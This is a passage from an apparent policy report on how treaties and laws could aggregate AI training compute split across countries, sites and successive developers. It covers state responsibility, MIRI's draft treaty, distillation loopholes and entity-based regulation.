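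Later law changed the rule for ships but kept the idea that one local element can be enough for jurisdiction. Under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the ship's flag state or the accused person's own state may prosecute over a collision on the high seas, so Turkey would probably lose the same case today. In 2018, judges of the International Criminal Court held that the court has jurisdiction if at least one element of a crime, or part of one, occurs in a member state. The case concerned the deportation of Rohingya people from Myanmar, which is not a member, to Bangladesh, which is. The decision interpreted the court's own statute, so it supports the same approach to a split run but does not settle the question.

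Northland can also regulate the run on the basis of nationality. Even under the stricter view that France defended in *Lotus*, a state may apply its criminal law to its own nationals abroad. A company is normally a national of the country where it is incorporated, so Northland may regulate what the company does at all four sites. It could still do so if the company moved every chip abroad. A subsidiary incorporated in Southland would normally be a national of Southland, but Northland could prohibit the parent company from using it for the run.

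A fifth country that hosts none of the sites could regulate the sale of the finished model, much as the EU applies its duties to models placed on its market wherever they were trained. Regulating the sale would give that country no power over the training itself, and may come too late if the concern is that the model exists at all.

A country's power to enforce its laws is much narrower than its power to make them. Southland can inspect or close only the data centre on its own territory. Northland can fine its company, but it can't send inspectors to Southland without Southland's consent. If Southland closes its site, the company can divide the work among the remaining three sites at 4 × 10^24 FLOP each. The total is still above the limit, but Southland no longer hosts any of the computing.

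### What each country must do

A country with jurisdiction over the run may regulate it but does not have to. Southland may count all 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP or only its own 3 × 10^24, unless it has accepted a duty to do otherwise.

No treaty in force appears to limit training compute. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) described the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. The closest law in force is the EU's AI Act, which would count the whole run if all four countries were members. But it is a law of one union with its own institutions, and crossing its threshold brings duties rather than a prohibition.

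Countries that want a treaty could choose among three ways of counting:

- Under a **local rule**, each country counts only the compute used on its territory.
- Under a **worldwide rule**, each country counts the total for any run that uses chips on its territory.
- Under a **home-state rule**, the coordinator's country counts everything, wherever the chips are.

If all four countries join, the rules give these results:

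| Rule | Compute each country counts | Who must require a licence | Largest run that needs no licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 3 × 10^24 in each | Nobody | 4 × 10^25, if split equally |
| Worldwide | 1.2 × 10^25 in each | All four | 10^25 |
| Home-state | 1.2 × 10^25 in Northland | Northland | 10^25 |

The local rule is the easiest to apply, because each authority needs only the records of its own data centres. It also respects territorial limits and gives local firms certainty. But it hardly limits the size of models, because a developer can use another 10^25 FLOP in each additional country. A run spread across 20 countries could reach 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice California's threshold, without needing a licence anywhere.

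The worldwide rule requires the company to get a licence from each of the four countries, and any of them can refuse, so a lenient authority in Eastland can't approve the run for everybody. If one country refuses, the company can continue the run if it can move the work to another, but every remaining country has to count the same total. The rule gives good protection if all the authorities apply it. It also creates more work, and the four authorities could set conflicting conditions. For example, Eastland might require the company to hand over details of its training method that Southland forbids it to export.

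Each authority also needs information about the three-quarters of the run that takes place abroad. Ansari observes that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom has an independent technical way to check whether a developer has avoided a threshold by spreading training across reporting boundaries. The worldwide rule would therefore depend at first on what the company declares and what the authorities tell each other.

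Very small contributions are another problem. If a university in a fifth country contributes 10^20 FLOP, its government has to count and license the whole run, even though the university did less than a hundred-thousandth of the work. The treaty could ignore countries that host less than 1% of a run. To stay below that share everywhere, a developer would have to split the run across more than 100 countries.

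The home-state rule avoids this duplication. The company applies for one licence, and the authority in Northland deals directly with the people who know the total. But the rule leaves the decision to Northland alone. If Northland wants to attract AI companies, it may approve runs that the others would refuse, as some countries have long attracted shipowners with lenient rules. The company could also set up a subsidiary in the most permissive country and call it the coordinator. A treaty would need to define a coordinator's home as either the place where it is incorporated or the place where the people who direct the run work.

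Northland also has to apply its decision to sites it can't enter. It can order the company to stop, and the company can stop sending instructions, but only Southland can close the Southland data centre if somebody there continues the run. The home-state rule as described doesn't require Southland to close it. Unless the treaty says otherwise, Southland remains free to act under its own law.

### If Westland stays outside, or nobody coordinates

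The next table changes the example in four ways and lists the countries that must require a licence.

| Situation | Local rule | Worldwide rule | Home-state rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westland outside, coordinator in Northland | Nobody | Northland, Eastland and Southland | Northland |
| Westland outside, coordinator in Westland | Nobody | Northland, Eastland and Southland | Nobody |
| Westland outside and hosting all the chips, coordinator in Northland | Nobody | Nobody | Northland |
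| All four inside, no coordinator | Nobody | All four, if they can establish the total | Nobody |

A treaty cannot impose duties on Westland without its consent. The other three can still count the compute used there when deciding what to allow on their own territory, because counting it places no obligation on Westland. The treaty has to include this compute explicitly. If it adds up only the compute in member countries, the total is 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the limit, and the run needs no licence.

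Under the worldwide rule, Northland, Eastland and Southland must license the run or stop their part of it. If they stop it, the company can move all the work to Westland. Using only the quarter of the chips already there, a 120-day run would take 480 days, but the company could shorten it by renting more. No member would then host any of the computing, so the worldwide rule would no longer apply. The home-state rule would still cover the run because the company is in Northland.

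Moving the coordinator has the opposite effect. If a company in Westland directs the run, no member has a duty to act under the home-state rule, even though three members host three-quarters of the work. Under the worldwide rule, those three must still count the total. A treaty with both rules would leave a gap only if the chips and the coordinator were both outside it. Closing that gap would require wider membership or limits on supplying chips to non-members. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue for both in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

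A run with no identifiable coordinator is harder to handle under the home-state rule than under the other rules. Suppose four independent groups, one in each country, use published software to average their updates among themselves. Each data centre has an owner and an address, but the run as a whole has neither, so no country is its home state. The treaty could name whoever first published the software or the starting model, but that person may have had no part in this run.

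The worldwide rule still gives each country somebody to regulate, namely the operator of the local site. The operator may not have been told the total but can often work it out. In a DiLoCo run every site receives the whole model, so anyone can count its parameters, and the shared schedule should state how much text the sites will use. If the model has 100 billion parameters and the schedule calls for 20 trillion tokens, the run will take

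6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

An operator could make this estimate before joining. It is harder with pipeline parallelism, where each site may see only some of the layers, or in an open run with no fixed end. A country could reasonably require operators to find out the planned total before taking part, and to refuse if nobody can give one.

### When is a state responsible?

If Southland has joined a treaty and the run goes ahead without a licence, other countries will want to know whether Southland has breached it. The usual guide is a set of 59 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them in December 2001. They also leave it to treaties and custom to define what states owe each other, so they can't turn a local rule into a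 worldwide one.

A state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. A private company's conduct is normally not attributable to any state. Under Article 8 of the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), it is attributable if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Under Article 11, it is also attributable if the state later adopts it as its own. Northland is therefore not responsible for the run merely because the company is based there. But if the treaty requires Northland to prevent unlicensed runs and it does nothing, that failure is itself a breach for which Northland is responsible.

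#### Adding acts together

Article 15 covers composite acts, which are series of actions or omissions that the law defines as wrongful when taken together. Genocide and apartheid are the classic examples. The International Law Commission (2007) explains in its commentary that the acts may occur at the same time or one after another, and that the number needed depends on the obligation. The breach occurs once enough of them have taken place, and is then treated as having begun with the first.

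Article 15 seems well suited to a compute limit, but it adds together the conduct of only one state. Suppose Eastland's government runs four training stages of 3 × 10^24 FLOP each on one model, and a treaty limits it to 10^25 FLOP in total. The first three stages bring the total to 9 × 10^24. The breach occurs a third of the way through the fourth stage and extends back to the start of the first. If four governments carry out one stage each, Article 15 doesn't combine the stages. Each state would be in breach only if the treaty made the worldwide total part of that state's own obligation.

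The wording of the treaty also affects when the breach begins. In the original example, a state would breach a duty to prevent private runs from exceeding 10^25 FLOP only when the run passes the limit, after day 100, because under Article 14 a duty to prevent an event is breached when the event occurs. If the treaty instead treats a state's continued hosting of such a run as a composite act, the breach occurs at the same moment but extends back to day 1. A duty not to let a run start without a licence would be breached on day 1 if the planned total was above the limit.

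Runs already under way when the treaty takes effect need a separate rule. A state can breach an obligation only while it is bound by it, so for composite acts the Commission counts only the acts that occur after the obligation took effect. If the treaty takes effect for all four countries at the end of day 30, the remaining 90 days of training total 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and a country could argue that the run never exceeded the limit while the treaty applied.

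#### Helping another state

Article 16 makes a state responsible for helping another state commit a wrongful act. The helper must know the circumstances, and the act must be one that would also be wrongful if the helper committed it. Suppose Northland's own government directs the run in breach of the treaty, and Southland's government provides its data centre knowing this. Southland is then responsible for its assistance. The Commission limits a helper's liability to the consequences of its own conduct, but says that where the help was essential, the injury can be attributed to both states.

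The article covers much less of the original example:

- It concerns help to a state, and the coordinator is a private company. Southland's help to the company is not obviously help to Northland in failing to regulate it.
- If Southland's government thinks the local firm is doing an unrelated job of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, it lacks the necessary knowledge. The Commission also refers to deliberate assistance, so a general subsidy for data centres would not be enough.
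- If Westland is outside the treaty and helps Northland break it, Westland is not responsible, because the same act would not be wrongful if Westland committed it.
- If Westland directs the run and Southland helps, Westland breaks no obligation, so there is no wrongful act for Southland to assist. Southland can still breach a separate duty of its own.

Article 17 covers a state that directs and controls another state's wrongful act, but it requires domination over that act. A Northland company sending instructions to a Southland data centre doesn't give Northland that kind of control over Southland.

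Bringing a case could also be difficult. The International Court of Justice will not decide whether one state is responsible if it would first have to rule on the conduct of another state that has not consented. If Northland does not consent, the Court may be unable to decide whether Southland helped Northland break the treaty, although other states can still protest.

#### Several responsible states

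Under Article 47, if several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, an injured state can hold each of them responsible, but it can't recover more in total than it lost. Whether the four countries have committed the same act depends on the treaty. If they set up a joint agency to direct the run, they probably have. If each only failed to control its own data centre, they have probably committed four separate breaches that contributed to one result. The Commission gives the example of several states that each discharge pollutants into the same river. Each state is responsible for its own conduct.

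A state can be separately responsible and still bear more than a small share of the responsibility. In the Corfu Channel case, Albania was responsible for damage to British ships because it failed to warn them of mines that another state had apparently laid. Nobody suggested that the other state's part reduced Albania's responsibility. By analogy, Southland could not excuse a breach of its own duty by pointing out that it hosted only a quarter of the run.

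No general rule requires each state to pay for the whole damage. A treaty can create one, as the convention on damage caused by space objects does for certain collisions. If objects launched by two states collide and injure a third state, it can claim full compensation from either. The two then divide the cost according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish fault. Under a similar rule for training runs, an injured state would not have to work out how much of the harm came from Southland's 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

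Compensation may matter less than stopping the run, since a dangerous model could exist for some time before it injures anyone. Under Article 48, if a treaty protects a common interest of its members, any member can demand that a breach stop, even if it has suffered no damage. Eastland could therefore demand that Southland close its site. After day 120 there would be no training left to stop, and a breach does not continue merely because its effects do, so the treaty would need a separate rule on what happens to the four copies of the finished model.

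### A duty not to help anyone

A treaty can close most of the gaps in Article 16 by prohibiting assistance directly. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this in its opening article, where each party promises never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention prohibits its parties from doing (*CWC Treaty*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site).

The word "anyone" means that the recipient of the help need not be a state. *Information About the Convention*, from NACWC, India's authority for the convention, describes the duty as covering activities by individuals, groups or other states. The activity also only has to be one that the convention prohibits to its own parties, so a party may not help a non-member make chemical weapons, even though the non-member has not accepted the prohibition.

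A similar clause in a compute treaty would bar Southland from hosting a quarter of a prohibited run, whether a Northland company or Westland's government directed it. It would also bar Northland's government from providing chips for a prohibited run that took place entirely in Westland. The clause would still depend on a clear definition of the prohibited activity. If the treaty prohibited only runs that used more than 10^25 FLOP within one country, the clause would not cover help with the split run, because no country hosts that much of it.

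Copying the words exactly could leave a government unsure whether every chip export or new power line counts as assisting "in any way". Most training runs, unlike the production of chemical weapons, would be lawful, and they would use the same chips, electricity and published software as prohibited ones. Limiting the duty to assistance that a government knows will serve a prohibited run would protect ordinary trade, but it would also reward governments for not asking. To prevent this, Southland could be required to ask the operator of a large site for the run's planned total compute worldwide and the coordinator's name before the work begins.

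## How could a threshold be written to count the parts together?

An authority can ask an operator for a run's total compute only if the law defines what to add up. Legislators can group the parts of a run by the model they produce, the machines that work together, the cables between those machines or the people in charge. Each method misses some split runs and includes some unrelated computing.

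Four invented cases show the differences. In each, training the model takes about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a rule with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP should cover all four.

1. Campuses: a company trains a model for 100 days at four campuses with 1,500 H100-equivalents each, joined by lines of 400 Gbit/s. It uses four sites because it could not get enough electricity at one.
2. Consortium: twenty universities train a model together with 300 H100-equivalents each, over lines of 10 Gbit/s. A joint office sets the schedule and combines the results.
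3. Volunteers: thousands of people lend machines with one or a few chips each over household connections. They use published software, and nobody approves the participants.
4. Successive firms: firm A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes the weights. Fifteen months after A began, an unrelated firm B starts to train the model further and adds 6 × 10^24. After another fifteen months, firm C does the same with 5 × 10^24. Each stage takes three months.

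Suppose the law also makes owners register any cluster above 5,000 H100-equivalents, as in an earlier example. No single site in the four cases is that large.

### Seven ways to link the parts

The most complete method starts from the finished model and counts every operation that shaped its parameters, whoever performed it. It includes the models that the finished one grew out of, its ancestors:

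compute of a model = its own training + the training of each ancestor, counted once.

For firm C's model, this comes to (5 + 6 + 9) × 10^24 = 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting each ancestor only once matters when a developer merges two versions of the same base. If the base took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and each version another 10^24, the merged model comes to 10^25, whereas counting the base twice would give 1.8 × 10^25. The ancestor rule covers all four cases. But it sets no minimum for how much compute a developer must add, so somebody who slightly adjusts a published model of 2 × 10^25 FLOP on one graphics card has also made a model above the threshold. The rule also doesn't specify who has to report, and firm C may not know how much compute A used.

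A law could instead count together all machines that work on one job. This rule covers the campuses, the consortium and the volunteers, whatever the speed of their connections, and it applies from the first day of training. It misses the successive firms, because they run three separate jobs. If the law refers to any shared "workload" and not only to training, it also covers volunteers who simulate proteins for medical research.

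A threshold could group machines by network speed, as the American proposal of 2024 did at 300 Gbit/s, but this covers only the campuses. The main attraction of this test is that an inspector can check a cable without knowing what the machines are doing. However, it also groups neighbouring data centres that have fast links but unrelated customers. Low-communication training can work at about 1 Gbit/s, which has made the test much weaker. Lowering the limit that far would group unrelated data centres and even households.

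Common ownership also links only the campuses, because the universities are independent of one another, as are firms A, B and C. If the law adds up everything an owner computes, it will wrongly place a company that trains ten unrelated models with 2 × 10^24 FLOP each above the threshold. A test based on who controls the run works better than one based on who owns the chips. It covers the consortium, through its joint office, and a developer who rents every site from somebody else.

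Limiting memory as well as speed makes some individual sites register that would otherwise be too slow to count, but it doesn't count separate sites together. The reason for including memory is that it restricts the size of the model a site can help to train. In the four cases, the sites are far below both limits, so nothing changes. The memory criterion has more effect when the limit is much lower, as in a draft treaty described below. It can wrongly cover sites that only run finished models for users, because that also takes a lot of memory.

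Drafters can add a time window to any of these rules. If the ancestor rule covers only the previous 12 months, A's compute no longer counts by the time B starts, and no firm passes 10^25. With the two-year window of European merger law, B's total is 1.5 × 10^25 and C's is 1.1 × 10^25, because C's total includes B's share but no longer includes A's. There is little reason for either window when the law counts compute by model, since the parameters still contain A's work however old it is. A window is more useful to a cloud company that must decide which of a customer's jobs to add together and cannot see whether they train the same model.

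Finally, the law can prohibit splitting a run to stay below the threshold. As described, none of the four cases breaks this rule, because the company split its run to get electricity and the firms never agreed on a plan. The rule would apply if A, B and C had arranged the sequence in advance to avoid reporting.

| What links the parts | Campuses | Consortium | Volunteers | Successive firms | What the rule wrongly covers |
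|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resulting model and its ancestors | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered from firm B on | Slight changes to large published models |
| Coordinated workload | Covered | Covered | Covered | Missed | Work other than AI, unless the rule is limited to training |
| Network speed above 300 Gbit/s | Covered | Missed | Missed | Missed | Linked data centres with unrelated work |
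| Common ownership | Covered | Missed | Missed | Missed | One owner's unrelated small models |
| Control of the run | Covered | Covered | Missed if nobody is in charge | Missed | Little |
| Memory as well as speed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Sites that only run finished models |
| Resulting model, within 12 months | Covered | Covered | Covered | Missed | Slight changes to recent large models |
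| Deliberate avoidance | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed, unless they planned it together | Little, if the authority has to prove the purpose |

A law can combine these links. It could add up compute by resulting model, make whoever controls the run responsible for reporting, and ignore later changes below a minimum size. A clause against deliberate avoidance would cover arrangements the drafters had not foreseen. Under such a law, the company and the joint office would have to report their runs, and firm B would have to find out or estimate what A had used. The law would also count the volunteers' run, but perhaps nobody would be able to report it, and checking the total is a lot to ask of someone who lends a single graphics card.

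### MIRI's draft treaty

The most complete published text is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Under the draft, by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states to stop the development of superintelligent AI. The draft's limits are far lower than those in any current law.

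| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Report in advance, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Above 10^23, in further training of a model older than the agreement | Prohibited |

Older models have a separate limit because many of them already exceed 10^24 FLOP and their weights are public. Nobody can recall them, but states can still try to prevent large changes to them.

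The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, and sets no condition on location. Four sites that each contribute 3 × 10^23 FLOP to one model therefore carry out a prohibited run of 1.2 × 10^24. The draft is less clear about successive runs. It applies its limits to each run, and neither the definitions nor the article on training expressly adds runs together. Three further runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP on an old model total 2.7 × 10^23, although each is below 10^23. The coalition could still stop them by refusing approval, which every run above 10^22 requires.

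Limits on training would be hard to check if anyone could own a large number of chips unobserved. The draft therefore also regulates hardware, through what it calls a covered chip cluster. In the 2025 version, this is any set of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents that meets one of three conditions:

- the chips are in the same place;
- the connections between the machines add up to more than 25 Gbit/s;
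- the chips are "networked to perform workloads together".

Each government has to make sure that all such clusters in its territory are in declared facilities, which inspectors can visit. The figure of 16 comes from the limits on training. With 8-bit numbers, an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 FLOP a second, so 16 of them at 50% utilisation perform

16 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP a second.

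At that speed, reaching 10^22 FLOP takes about a week and reaching 10^24 takes two years. A single group of chips just below the limit could therefore do a small run but would struggle to do a prohibited one. Scher and colleagues add that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many. They considered a lower limit, such as 8 H100s, but smaller groups are harder to find.

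The three conditions correspond to different options in the table above. The speed condition applies to machines that could work together, whether or not they do. For most public runs, the condition that matters is the workload condition, which covers machines working together however slow their connections. INTELLECT-1 had up to 14 participants with eight H100s each, so no participant had more than half the limit, but together they had up to 112 H100s. Each participant in Covenant-72B had at least eight B200s, equivalent to about 18 H100s, which is enough to form a covered cluster on their own.

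On a literal reading, the workload condition also covers far more than AI training. The draft counts hardware not designed for AI if somebody could repurpose it effectively, which may include many gaming cards. The computers of a few thousand volunteers who simulate proteins would then form one covered cluster. Since a covered cluster has to be in a declared facility, and these computers are in thousands of homes, the rule would in effect prohibit the project. It would also in effect prohibit an open training run, even one far below 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues can accept restrictions on open training because they want to stop most AI development, but a country that only wants reports on large runs should limit the workload condition to training and exempt very small participants.

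The draft contains two provisions against avoidance. Owners may keep smaller groups of chips unmonitored only if nobody networks them into a covered cluster, moves them between sites to defeat monitoring or uses them for prohibited training. During the first 120 days, when governments have to gather existing clusters into declared facilities, they must not break up a cluster to bring it below the limit. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence, which avoids the difficulty American prosecutors had in proving why people divided their cash deposits. That presumption suits a treaty that prohibits these runs altogether, but in an ordinary reporting law it would be unfair to companies that split runs to get enough electricity.

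Any fixed number can become outdated, so the head of the coalition's technical body may immediately change the training limits or the size of a covered cluster if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The United States and China each have a veto on the Council.

#### The memory criterion of 2026

In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* announced that a set of chips now also counts as a covered cluster if it has more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes in total, at 80 each). The 2025 text had already prohibited split runs through the workload condition. But an inspector who found one small site might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger run, whereas anyone can establish how much memory a site contains.

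Rahman, who works at MIRI, found in simulations that a limit on speed alone favours sites with a lot of memory for their speed, because they can hold a larger model and still stay below the limit. According to Rahman, the memory criterion reduces the largest model an unregistered site can hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The best size for a run of 10^25 FLOP is about 290 billion, as calculated earlier. A model of 240 billion parameters would train on about 1.5 times the best ratio of text to parameters, which wastes little compute. A model of 91 billion would train on ten times the best ratio, and in Rahman's simulator only about 54% of the compute is then useful. A developer could avoid this with pipeline parallelism, though training would be somewhat less efficient.

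Both of MIRI's accounts of the effect say that a hidden run would need about five times as many sites, but they differ on the cost. The April announcement says that the change "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training frontier-scale models, while Rahman's May paper puts the increase at roughly 50% for a model of 10^25 FLOP. Neither explains the difference. They may hold different things constant, since reaching 10^25 operations costs less than making a model as good as before. The announcement summarised a report that had not yet appeared, so the paper's figure is probably better, although it is still a simulated estimate. Neither account claims that the criterion makes a hidden run impossible.

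Rahman expects the criterion to burden few others, because a typical server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of memory. It will burden more as chips improve. A server with eight B200s has about 1,500 gigabytes and exceeds the limits on both memory and speed, so a laboratory could come to own a covered cluster by replacing a single H100 server with a B200 one.

### Models built from other models

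The ancestor rule needs a minimum size for changes and a decision on whether a model's teachers count as ancestors. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) propose answers to both in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. They examine four ways to make a model more capable without passing a threshold. Three of them start from an existing model and so resemble the case of the successive firms, though none of the four involves splitting a run across sites.

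#### Further training

California's vetoed 2024 bill shows how a rule on modified models can fail to count the parts together. It counted fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations or more, but apparently only if the original model was already above 10^26. If one firm had trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another had added 6 × 10^25, the law would not have covered the result, even though the total of 1.5 × 10^26 was above 10^26.

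Counting every change would go too far the other way. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the original compute, and at the end of 2024 the website Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore suggest that American law count further training only once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They derive the figure as follows:

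1. A model's measured loss varies by about 1% by chance, so only an improvement of about 2% is clearly real.
2. In the scaling law they use, loss falls in proportion to compute^(−0.15).
3. Reducing the loss by 2% therefore takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4% more, which they round up.

This result depends heavily on the exponent. In their study of DiLoCo, Google's researchers fitted a curve with an exponent of about −0.048, at which a 2% improvement takes about 52% more compute. The exponent of −0.15 seems to describe only the part of the loss that further training can remove, which would make 15% too low by the paper's own reasoning. The EU's limit of one third lies between 15% and 52%, so there is no strong technical reason to prefer 15%.

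The more useful part of the proposal is counting several additions together. In a chain of firms that each add 14%, the second firm brings the total addition to 30%, which is above the 15% minimum, so its model counts. The same principle would close the gap in the EU's guidelines that might let nine firms each add a third. In the test case, B adds 67% to A's compute and C adds 33% to the total it receives, so both additions are well above the minimum.

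#### Teachers and larger copies

A student model trained on a teacher model's output contains none of the teacher's parameters, so the ancestor rule above would not count the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that the law could either cover a student whenever its teacher was above the threshold, or lower the threshold for students to reflect the compute they save. They estimate the saving at up to a factor of ten, which would lower the EU's threshold to 10^24 FLOP for such models.

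The remedies give different results for the earlier example, in which ten models trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each teach an eleventh. The Commission would count about 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP for the student. The first remedy misses the student because none of its teachers is above 10^25 FLOP, while the lower threshold covers it. The lower threshold would also cover many weaker models, because it assumes a tenfold saving in compute, which is the top of the range. In the paper's chart of distilled language models, the best ones save 60% of the compute, a factor of 2.5. Some of the largest savings come from agents trained by reinforcement learning, and these may be a poor guide to language models.

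A stricter law could add the teachers' entire compute to the student's, for a total of about 9.5 × 10^25. That would be hard to apply, because text written by AI models is now common on the internet and almost every new model learns from some of it. Limiting the rule to text that a developer generated or ordered for training would avoid this problem.

A developer can also enlarge a trained model by adding new parameters and then training the result. In experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, this took between 20% and 76% less compute than training from scratch. For enlarged models, they would lower the EU's threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or to 2 × 10^24 to be cautious. The fourth technique they discuss is using more compute when the model answers questions, which doesn't depend on how the model was made. They would convert some of that compute into an equivalent amount of training compute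 and add it to the total.

One objection to these proposals is that they give up simplicity, which CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* lists among the advantages of compute thresholds. If a law has a different threshold for each technique, a developer and a regulator first have to agree on how the model was made, and many models combine several techniques. Pistillo and Villalobos also acknowledge that their conversion factors come from experiments that weren't designed to measure them. The case for adding up the actual operations across sites and successive firms is therefore stronger than the case for adjusting the total afterwards, because adding them up requires no conversion factors.

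Even a tenfold lower threshold would have burdened few developers at the end of 2024, when fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and fewer than 40 had trained one above 10^24. Those counts are nearly two years old and rise every year.

### Does decentralised training defeat thresholds altogether?

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the US Office of Science and Technology Policy, thinks that better drafting will not save compute thresholds. He made the argument in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, soon after the Californian veto of 2024. It runs as follows:

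1. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more and more developers, including small ones. Legislators will have to raise it.
2. Developers also learn to do more with the same compute. Ball notes that 18 months after GPT-4 appeared, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on some important tests. A higher threshold therefore misses models that would have been at the frontier shortly before.
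3. New methods move compute to places the law doesn't count. OpenAI's o1 models, which improve by reasoning for longer before they answer, were the latest example.
4. Decentralised training lets a developer divide the computing that is left.

Ball considers rules that would make data centres check the identity of customers who rent enough computing power to train a large model. Checking every customer would be too burdensome, so the rules need a threshold. An evader who knows the threshold could split the training run across three or four facilities, or many more, and stay below the limit at each.

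In 2024 Ball did not know whether a developer could split a run across data centres with different owners or different kinds of chips. Covenant-72B and Google's test with mixed chips have since removed much of that doubt. Ball did not expect the leading American companies to hide their compute, but he was concerned that some other actor might.

His example is a good objection to thresholds that apply to one customer at one facility, but a much weaker one to thresholds that apply to a model, because a developer who rents from four data centres still has to report the model under the EU's law or California's. Redefining the threshold solves only part of the problem, because no data centre has a record of the total and so the total is hard to detect. A government could let data centres combine their records on the same customer, but this would require a shared register and would not help against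 a customer who used several names.

The usual reply to the first two steps is that a threshold should only be a filter. Pistillo and colleagues want every threshold to come with a procedure for updating it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) leaves the more demanding decisions to thresholds based on capabilities and risk. On this view, a filter does little harm by letting through a small model as good as the frontier model of two years ago, provided regulators have already studied what such models can do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a threshold that rises over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems.

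That answer works for a law about the newest models, but not for a treaty meant to keep everybody below a fixed level of capability, because the threshold would have to fall as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability drops to a third every year. At that rate, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 5 after one year and below 2 after two to keep the same level of safety. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually exceed it. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, a much larger intervention than counting compute. For a treaty of this kind, the second step of Ball's argument is a bigger problem than decentralised training.

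### Regulating the developer instead

Ball proposes instead that regulation stop using the model as its unit. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that reasoning models were plainly at the frontier, yet thresholds written before they existed would not have covered them. He adds that future systems may keep learning after release, so their parameters would change constantly and it would be unclear where one model ends and the next begins.

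In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that laws for frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. A legislature could define a large developer, for example, by how much it spends on AI research or how much computing it uses in a year. The duties would apply to how the company works as a whole, including its security and internal tests, so splitting a training run across sites would not change them.

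This suits the company with four campuses well, and it avoids the question of whether two versions of a system are one model. It works less well for the other three cases. Each of the twenty universities may spend little on AI, and their joint office might own nothing. The volunteers are not a company. The law would cover each of firms A, B and C only if that firm was large enough on its own, so a small firm could train a published model past 10^25 FLOP unnoticed. A large developer would also have duties even if all its current models were small and harmless, though supporters could reasonably answer that the company has the means to build dangerous ones.

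An entity-based law also needs an aggregation rule. If the law covers companies that spend more than $1 billion a year, a group could avoid it by dividing its research among three subsidiaries that spend $400 million each. The law would have to count affiliates together, as California's already does for revenue, and it would need a rule for joint ventures between independent companies. Grouping companies is easier than adding up compute, because company and tax law have long dealt with corporate groups, and accounts record who owns what.

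*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats all thresholds as compromises between what a legislator would like to regulate and what somebody can measure. This applies to a company's spending as much as to a model's compute. Spending is a weak guide to how dangerous a model is, and some kinds of company can keep it private or record it under another heading. Compute is more closely related to capability, but an entity test, such as one based on company spending, still applies when training methods change.

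A related American idea is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes binding rules for its members under the supervision of a public agency. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering one for AI. All frontier developers would have to obey its rules, and they could appeal first to the supervising agency and then to the federal courts. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body or that it would stifle development. The body could change its technical definitions faster than a legislature can, which would help when a new training method appears. But somebody would still have to decide who counts as a frontier developer and, if the definition were based on compute, whose compute to add together.

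The two approaches can also be used together. California's SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. A law could instead make either test sufficient, so that it always covers large developers and covers others once they help train a model above the compute threshold. The entity test would cover companies whose training methods the compute rule fails to count, and the compute rule would cover a consortium or a small firm that continues training another developer's model.

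## Could authorities tell that the parts belong together?

A rule that adds up the parts of a run works only if somebody knows what the parts are. The developer usually does, and current laws rely on the developer to report the run's total compute. If the developer reports too little or nothing, an authority must find the hardware, link the sites to one run, and prove the total.

An authority could succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. In an earlier example, a developer rented a site from each of four cloud companies for a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. An authority could easily find the four data centres, but it might not know that they trained one model. An employee at one site could reveal the link without knowing how much computing the other three sites did.

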